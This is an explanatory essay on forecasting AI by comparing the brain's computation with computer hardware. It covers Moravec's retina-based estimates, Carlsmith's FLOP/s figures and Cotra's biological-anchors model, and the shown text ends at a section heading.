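# Comparing Brain and Machine Computation to Estimate AI Capability

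## What is counted when brains and computers are compared

One way to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) is to compare the computation of brains and machines. A forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs and when computers will supply as much at a price someone will pay, then takes that date as evidence about when machines could do what people do. The best-known early version of the method is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who stated its premise in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), writing that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a more elaborate model on the same comparison, drawing on an estimate of the brain's computation by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith.

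### Operations, rates and totals

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The legal definition in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act is slightly wider because it also includes an "assignment", which stores such a number under a name.

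FLOPs (floating-point operations) measure a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its rate. The V100, an Nvidia chip common in AI work around 2020, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Training ResNet-152, a program that recognises objects in photographs, took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. One V100 at full speed would take about 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day, to perform that many operations, and a hundred would perform the same total in about a quarter of an hour.

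Estimates of the brain's computation are usually rates, so a forecaster who wants a total has to multiply by a length of time. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. A machine running at that rate over a person's first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, would perform about 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Moravec used an older measure, MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is any single step of a processor, so fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers counts as much as multiplying them. He estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but no fixed rate converts instructions into FLOPs. Older estimates use instructions, "calculations" or bits per second, and two of them may differ by a factor of a few only because of their units.

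### Neurons and synapses, parameters and tokens

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron signals with a spike, a brief jump in voltage that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, junctions with other neurons, where a spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter account of his study, puts the number of synapses at roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's strength as a single number, its weight, which changes with experience.

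An artificial neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. People often liken a parameter to a synapse, because both determine how strongly one unit affects another. The likeness is loose, because brains also signal through chemicals that diffuse widely, through direct electrical contacts between cells and in several other ways. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this matters for thinking. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks as a brain, so his estimates do not depend on any such resemblance.

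Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, read and write text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOPs per parameter. In training it must also work backwards from its error to a correction for every parameter, and that adds about four more. Hence the common rule of thumb:

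training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Patel and Singh (2026) apply this rule to Meta's LLaMA-3 70B in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. For some newer designs, which send each token through only part of the network, the relevant count is the number of parameters each token uses. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each token.

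### Running, training and discovering

People comparing brains and computers can easily confuse three amounts of computation: those needed to run a system, to train it, and to find out how to build it.

Running compute is a rate. A statement such as "10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain" is only about running compute, and it assumes that somebody already has the right software. Training compute is a total, usually far larger than the compute needed for any single use of the finished system. ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one image, a billionth of what its training took. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. It takes so much compute because each trial means running the system again. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training. Computers fast enough to run a human-level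 system could therefore exist for years before anyone could afford to train one.

Before training a final model, developers have to discover which network designs, data and training procedures work, and most of what they try never reaches the public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The latter two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest of the money paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. These estimates have wide error margins. Discovery's share of the FLOPs may be smaller than its share of the spending, because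 experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run. The estimates also omit everything the companies took from earlier published research. A rival that knows what worked can skip much of the exploration.

An adult's thinking roughly corresponds to running an AI model, childhood learning to training it, and evolution to the search for its design. How a forecaster draws these parallels can change the estimate greatly. According to a guide to Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, she estimates that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOPs. That is seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the 10²⁴ FLOPs of a single upbringing.

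### Enough, the minimum, and equivalent

Even if someone established a number for the brain's computation, it could mean several things, which Carlsmith illustrates with a bridge. A builder wants to cross a river and knows of only one existing bridge. If it is made of brick, the builder can count the bricks and conclude that, for example, 100,000 are enough, but can't tell from the count how few a cleverer design would need. If the bridge is made of steel, the builder can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent to" until someone specifies what the two bridges must have in common.

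Carlsmith estimates a computing rate, F, that is sufficient but not necessarily the minimum. A computer with F FLOP/s could perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given suitable software, so F is an upper limit on the minimum rate needed. A machine that matched people with a thousandth of F would not contradict his estimate, but would make it much less useful for forecasting. The minimum could also be close to F. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

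"Equivalent to the brain" is the vaguest of the three expressions, and Carlsmith finds four meanings in it. It can refer to the FLOP/s needed to match the brain's performance by any means, to match it in a brain-like way, or to match it with a system that realistic training and engineering could find. It can also refer to some other analogy with human-made computers. Forecasters need something close to the third meaning, because a very efficient program that nobody can find will not make AI capabilities arrive sooner. But the third meaning is also the hardest to estimate from the brain, because it depends on what engineers know.

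### What an operation count leaves out

A computer needs adequate memory and communication as well as arithmetic. In his estimate, Carlsmith assumes that it has both, and he warns that his figures alone don't show which actual computers could match a person. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moravec rated animals and machines by megabytes of memory as well as by MIPS.

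Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored numbers, is often a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters again for each token. A data-centre chip of the early 2020s might perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and read about 4 × 10¹² bytes per second. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, occupies 20 billion bytes, so the chip can read through it 200 times a second and write 200 tokens. Each token takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, so the chip performs 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.4 percent of its rated speed. Serving many users at once raises the percentage, because the chip can then use each reading of the parameters for many tokens.

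The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips, at 64-bit precision, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Large models also run on many chips that constantly exchange small messages, so the delay of each message matters more than the volume the network can carry. The brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place, so if a conventional computer imitated it, much of the work might be moving data.

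FLOP counts also don't account for precision. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers is one FLOP, and so is multiplying two 8-bit numbers, though the 8-bit multiplication needs much less circuitry. Denain and Wu list the same chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit numbers. They also assume that the main phase of training achieves only 15 to 35 percent of the advertised rate.

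The count also leaves out energy. Patel and Singh cite a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching one 64-bit number from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for the arithmetic itself. They also cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A brain that runs on 20 watts would use about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years.

FLOPs are still a useful measure, because a machine must carry out the operations its task requires, and FLOPs are easier to measure than the quality of data or ideas. But the number on a chip's data sheet is a maximum, and for some kinds of work the chip performs far below it.

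### The basic forecasting model

Most forecasts in this tradition fit one formula. The forecast date is the first year in which

hardware per dollar × spending × software gain ≥ requirement

Effective compute is the product of hardware per dollar, spending and software gain. Hardware per dollar is the number of FLOPs that a dollar buys, and spending is the number of dollars that a developer puts into the project. Software gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced the necessary computation since a reference year, so it equals 1 in that year. The requirement is the number of FLOPs that the task would take with the reference year's methods. Cotra's model has this form. Moravec's is a simpler case in which the requirement is a rate, spending is the price of one computer, and there is no separate term for software.

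Spending should be a separate term because cheaper computing does not guarantee that researchers have more of it. Moravec recounts that AI researchers worked on $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and on $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Budgets fell as fast as prices, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for three decades. It also matters whose spending the forecaster counts. In a published exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog retrospective, also lists the length of the training run separately, since the same chips perform more FLOPs if they train one model for longer.

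An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOPs. In year 0, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the largest project spends $100 million. Each year, the number of FLOPs a dollar buys grows by a quarter, spending doubles, and the software gain quadruples.

| Year | FLOPs per dollar | Spending | Software gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × 10¹⁸ | $100 million | 1 | 10²⁶ |
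| 1 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | $200 million | 4 | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.56 × 10¹⁸ | $400 million | 16 | 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 1.95 × 10¹⁸ | $800 million | 64 | 10²⁹ |
| 4 | 2.44 × 10¹⁸ | $1.6 billion | 256 | 10³⁰ |

Effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches the requirement in year 4. With steady growth there is a shortcut:

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ effective compute now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If the true requirement is a hundred times larger, the date moves by only two years. If software stops improving, the wait becomes just over ten years, and spending would have to reach about $100 billion by then. A large error about the brain therefore shifts the date less when growth is fast than when it is slow. The hypothetical software gain used here is generous, since Cotra, according to Epoch AI, assumed a doubling only every two to three years. In all these cases, reaching the requirement means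 that someone could pay for the computation, not that they would have the data and method to use it.

Moravec holds that hardware is the main constraint and that machines will match people at roughly the time affordable computers match the brain. Cotra holds that the deciding factor is the computation needed for training, which she estimates from several biological quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose dispute with her is the subject of Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, objects that the requirement depends on methods nobody has found yet, so biological figures are of little use in predicting when machines will match people. These positions reflect narrower disagreements about how much information the senses deliver to the brain, whether a machine needs as much, and what share of the brain serves perception and movement, which a machine built for reasoning might not need.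 People and AI systems also seem to need very different amounts of data to learn the same thing, and forecasters disagree about what follows from that. They also disagree about how quickly better software lowers the computation required.

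## The case for hardware as the yardstick: Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was writing programs that judged distance by comparing two camera images. His computer, a PDP-10, performed just under a million instructions per second, far too few to process the images as they arrived. He reasoned that if it couldn't keep up with one basic function of sight, it was much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed and argued in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory, and he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

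To measure the shortfall, Moravec estimated how many switching operations the brain performs, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and arrived at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10. Other researchers thought this was extremely pessimistic. But when he wrote up the estimate in 1974, he also charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen a hundredfold each decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. Intel had begun putting a whole computer on one chip. He calculated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million such chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could develop the software on the machine as it grew.

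### What faster machines made possible

The best evidence for Moravec's view came from robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec lists what thirty years of computer vision had achieved at each speed. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, well enough to guide a cruise missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough to give a robot a coarse three-dimensional sense of its surroundings, and 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter. Programs that could find objects in clutter already existed and lacked only speed, taking about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine.

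Faster machines also changed how people wrote software. In the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and speech and handwriting recognition developed in a similar way. This is Moravec's best answer to McCarthy, because it suggests that some of the missing ideas depended on hardware. A learning program with many adjustable settings is of little use until computers are fast enough to adjust them.

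### The retina calculation

To turn this general view into a forecast, Moravec needed a conversion factor between nerve tissue and computation. He could estimate one by comparing a part of the nervous system whose function was known with a computer program that did the same job. He used the retina, the thin sheet of tissue at the back of the eye. It contains about 100 million neurons, and its light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to differences in brightness, across space or over time, in one small patch of the image, so in effect it detects an edge or a movement. Robot-vision programs also detected edges and movements.

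Few other parts of the brain would have suited Moravec's comparison. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, says its function can be specified fairly unambiguously. He doubts that anyone can do the same for small regions deeper in the brain, because they are so heavily interconnected.

The calculation has three steps:

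1. A million optic-nerve fibres, each reporting about ten times a second, deliver 10⁷ detections per second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

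Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and using that rate would raise the result fivefold.

Moravec's method has the advantage of requiring no theory of how neurons compute. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Paul Hughes objected that microtubules, tiny structures inside each cell, might also compute, which he thought would make the estimate at least a hundred times too low. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina accomplishes, so his estimate already included the contribution of any such mechanism. His reply is sound if the retina does nothing more than detect edges and motion.

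Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. He admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure is an estimate of the compute needed to run very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of the 100 million MIPS he estimated. Computers had had about the same ratio throughout their history. But the one byte per synapse is a guess, and he attributes the ratio in computers to what customers chose to buy, so the agreement adds little support for his estimate.

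### The Deep Blue check

Moravec's other check used chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose machine would have needed about 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second, or roughly 3 million MIPS, to match Deep Blue. That is about a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain could work at 1/30 efficiency on a problem as strange as chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

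The chess comparison supports Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power only very weakly, because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency at chess. If the brain were equivalent to 10¹³ instructions per second, the same reasoning would give an efficiency of about a third, and if it were equivalent to 10¹⁶, about 1/3,000. Neither figure is obviously absurd. The efficiency figure would also change if a better chess program could play equally well while examining fewer positions, even though Kasparov's brain would be the same.

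Another example in Moravec's paper shows how far such ratios can vary. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. By the reasoning Moravec applied to chess, the mathematicians had been using their brains with an efficiency below one part in two million. EQP also fits McCarthy's view better than Moravec's, since a slow computer was enough for this abstract reasoning.

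### What Moravec predicted

Moravec forecast both when hardware would become affordable and when machines would match people, and later accounts sometimes confuse the two. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) scaled up the retina's computation by the number of neurons and estimated the brain's at 10¹³ operations per second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. He titled the relevant part of the book "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and he expected robots to reason far better than people within half a century.

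Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited the book as a prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and others disputed his reading. The passage about 2010 concerns only when a supercomputer would be fast enough. Yudkowsky's date follows only if one also assumes that somebody would promptly use such a machine for AI and would have the software. Moravec rejected the first assumption in his 1998 paper, asking why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people are available. The year 2028 is also partly an inference, since the book gives no single precise date for human-level AI.

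By 1998 Moravec was scaling from the retina to the brain by volume instead of neuron count, which raised his brain estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030. That required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings, from the 500 MIPS he gives for AI programs in 1998. Computing power was then doubling about every twelve months, and at that rate computers would reach the estimate in about 2016. With a doubling every eighteen months the date would be about 2024, and with one every two years about 2033. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves any of these dates by only three to seven years, so the forecast did not require a precise estimate. He allowed another half century for machines to overtake people at everything, including movement and social interaction. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, he expected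 a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

Ten years later, Moravec (2009) was slightly less optimistic about hardware. In an article also called *Rise of the Robots*, he kept the figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and he thought closing the remaining gap would take another 20 or 30 years, until sometime between about 2029 and 2039. He still expected robots to surpass human intelligence well before 2050.

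All the later hardware dates depend on Moravec's assumption that a machine "brain" makes economic sense only at about $1,000. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found this hard to understand. A $1,000 computer that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, while a person's work can be worth hundreds of times as much. She expected somebody to build human-level AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, which would bring Moravec's date forward by a little over a decade. David Villa had similarly argued in the peer commentary that $20 million would be a reasonable price just to prove such a machine possible. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions and that nobody with that much money saw the need.

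Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a similar method, scaling up from brain regions whose functions engineers had already imitated. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he treated 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to match the human brain. Grace estimated that, at 2015 prices, hardware meeting Moravec's figure would cost about $3 an hour and hardware meeting Kurzweil's about $1,000 an hour.

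### Whether the retina is a fair sample

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The resulting estimate can be wrong about how much computation it takes to match the retina, what factor to scale that up by, or whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina.

Moravec's estimate of 100 instructions per detection is probably too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith lists neuroscientists' findings that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppresses its output while the eye jumps from one point to another.

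The scaling factor, by contrast, is probably too high. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives it an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. That would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina. Geometry suggests that the area lies between the two estimates, since an eyeball about 24 millimetres across has a surface of about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina lines more than half of the inside. With an area of about 1,000 square millimetres and either thickness, the brain is between 3,000 and 10,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives slightly less than 10¹³ instructions per second.

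It is also unclear whether volume is the right basis for the comparison. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred to count neurons because the brain and retina are built so differently. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small by one or two orders of magnitude, but he had the direction wrong, since a smaller factor lowers the estimate, to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Moravec defended volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He added that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. This is a good argument against counting neurons and at least as good a one for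 counting synapses, which gives a factor of 100,000 to a million.

More recent models of the retina give much higher figures. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire in response to natural scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on salamander cells. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, where 1 would be perfect and the retina's own reliability is about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells, and their network captured around 80 percent of the explainable variation. Carlsmith estimates that the salamander network needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the primate network about 10⁸, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. For a million cells, the totals are 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone.

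The table gives Carlsmith's whole-brain results, in operations per second, for each way of scaling up.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's retina (10⁹) | From the salamander network (10¹³) | From the primate network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
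| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The results span eight orders of magnitude, and most of the spread comes from the choice of retina model. There is good reason to distrust the high end, because the networks predict the firing of individual cells, which is harder than finding edges and probably harder than anything a robot would need for sight. The computation per cell also depends heavily on how many cells share the network's first layer, which accounts for most of the computation. For the salamander network, it is about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell with around ten cells and about 10⁷ with 2,500, and Carlsmith is unsure which number of cells to use. But both networks handle only small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes, and neither adapts to changing light, so a complete model might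 need more computation.

The rest of the brain may not work like the retina. The retina is probably less able to change with experience, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals travel through it mostly in one direction, with little feedback. Sandberg suspected that the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much more computing power than a flat sheet. Moravec granted that the retina is "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a program to compare with it. He thought that extrapolating from the retina could make the estimate for the whole brain too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina must be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average tissue. But the retina must also be transparent, and evolution may have found better designs for tissue without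 that constraint.

### The visual cortex as a larger sample

One remedy is to start from a larger and more typical part of the brain. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec extends his argument to the visual cortex, where about ten billion neurons build on the retina's output by detecting the orientations and colours at each point of the image. He assumes that neurons in the rest of the brain do about as much computation as these. A more direct comparison became possible once programs could label photographs about as well as people. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* compares the best image-recognition programs with the visual cortex and scales up to the whole brain.

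ResNet-152, the image-recognition network described earlier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs per image, or 10¹¹ FLOP/s at ten images a second. If it did everything the visual cortex does, and the visual cortex held a tenth of the brain's neurons, scaling up by neuron count would put the whole brain at about 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also helps people judge depth, follow movement and guide their hands, and nobody knows what share of its work is labelling photographs. If the share is 1 percent, the estimate for the whole brain rises to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and if it is 0.01 percent, to 10¹⁶.

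For this reason Carlsmith gives both versions of the method less weight than estimates built up from synapses and neurons, which he puts at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He worries mainly that neuroscientists don't know well enough what the visual cortex does, and that the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also doubts that existing programs reproduce the whole function of either. He takes the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low, and the high figures from the retina networks as even weaker evidence.

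### Whether computer power was the limiting factor

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing power would not be enough to predict when AI will arrive unless a lack of computer power was what held researchers back. Hanson doubted that Moravec had shown this. Chess, speech recognition and image analysis had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge. Progress in the fields Moravec cited might therefore be a poor guide to progress in the others.

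Moravec replied that these researchers, McCarthy among them, had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. Most human know-how is unconscious, he argued, and reproducing it would require trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained his position: "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

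Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, argued that speed was only one necessary condition. He pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines capable of many logical inferences per second and had achieved little. Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas he estimated that AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a strong reply to McCarthy, since it makes it hard to believe that a 1-MIPS machine needed only better ideas to match a person in every area. It doesn't answer Duch, because a machine with enough power could still lack the right program.

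Hanson also objected that if computing power sets the pace of progress, a funder should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec worked out a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. In this model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough hardware for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers sharing the same budget would have it in year 14. But he didn't believe ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, and more attempts make a lucky one more likely. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete until it included how many trials were needed and what each one cost. Moravec had estimated only that evolution produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", and he gave no such figure for engineers.

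## The case for counting training: Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had no figure for how much trial and error engineers would need to build a machine with human abilities. In modern AI, much of the trial and error happens during training, and a forecaster can count it in FLOPs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts that total. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra pictures economic growth rising from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She asks when some developer will be able and willing to pay for training a single model that could have this effect.

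By 2020 the brain's computing speed had become a poor guide to that date. Ten V100 chips have a combined rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Large companies owned thousands of these chips but had no program that could do a person's work on ten of them. Developers obtain such programs by training.

Nobody can measure the training compute of a model that doesn't exist yet, so Cotra made six estimates of it, her "biological anchors", each based on figures from biology. Three use the same figure, the brain's rate of computation, and differ only in how much experience they assume the model needs for each piece of feedback. All six assume the AI methods of 2020, and she accounts for later improvements separately.

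### One human lifetime

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra supposes that people take about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach their most productive level:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

This is a small number by AI standards. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOPs and cost about $1 million to train. At the same price, a lifetime's worth of computation would have cost $10 million.

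Cotra thought the real requirement would be much higher, even if a lifetime was the right starting point. Her main reason was that AI models learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also start with useful assumptions, for example about faces, solid objects and the structure of language, which a model has to acquire during training or get from its designers. Paul Christiano also found that human inventions were typically three to five orders of magnitude more costly to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and Cotra considers training more like manufacturing a brain than running one.

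Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's estimate by three orders of magnitude, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary, which gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOPs. She then argued that if 10²³ FLOPs or slightly more were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have done it, because the profits would have been enormous and the cost modest. So she ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOPs and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸.

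The argument from company spending is strong against the lowest values, since developers had already tried runs of that size, but weaker against values a thousand times higher. Companies in 2020 may have avoided larger runs because they didn't know what those runs would achieve, and within five years some were paying for runs thousands of times larger than AlphaStar's. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

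### A network the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her weight, 65 percent, on three anchors that use the brain only to estimate how large the model must be. She then asks how much data such a model would need, judging by the networks people had already trained. The formula is:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the compute, in FLOP/s, that the model uses when it works at human speed. D is the number of data points, the separate pieces of feedback it learns from. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience that go into each data point.

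Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. Rohin Shah, who summarised her model in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, explains that the brain figure needs some adjustment because the brain's computation is the same whenever someone estimates it. A forecaster using the unadjusted figure in 1980 would have reached the same requirement as one in 2020, despite forty years of better methods. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement. Human-made devices tend to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts, which suggests a higher figure. But a transformative model could do without many skills our ancestors needed to survive, and Cotra thought this lowered the figure by about a factor of ten. She also compared models with animals. AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she found it reasonable to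 call the two about equally sophisticated.

Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOPs per parameter each time it processes an input. She expects a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the model would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value is 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

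Larger networks need more data, and Cotra assumes that D grows as the number of parameters raised to a power, α. Many theoretical results suggest that α is 1, so doubling the parameters doubles the data. Experiments had given values from 0.37 to 1.39, depending on the kind of problem and what the researchers measured. She settled on 0.8. Her published medians correspond to about 10¹⁴ data points, so with a horizon of one second the training run would take 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOPs.

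### Horizon length

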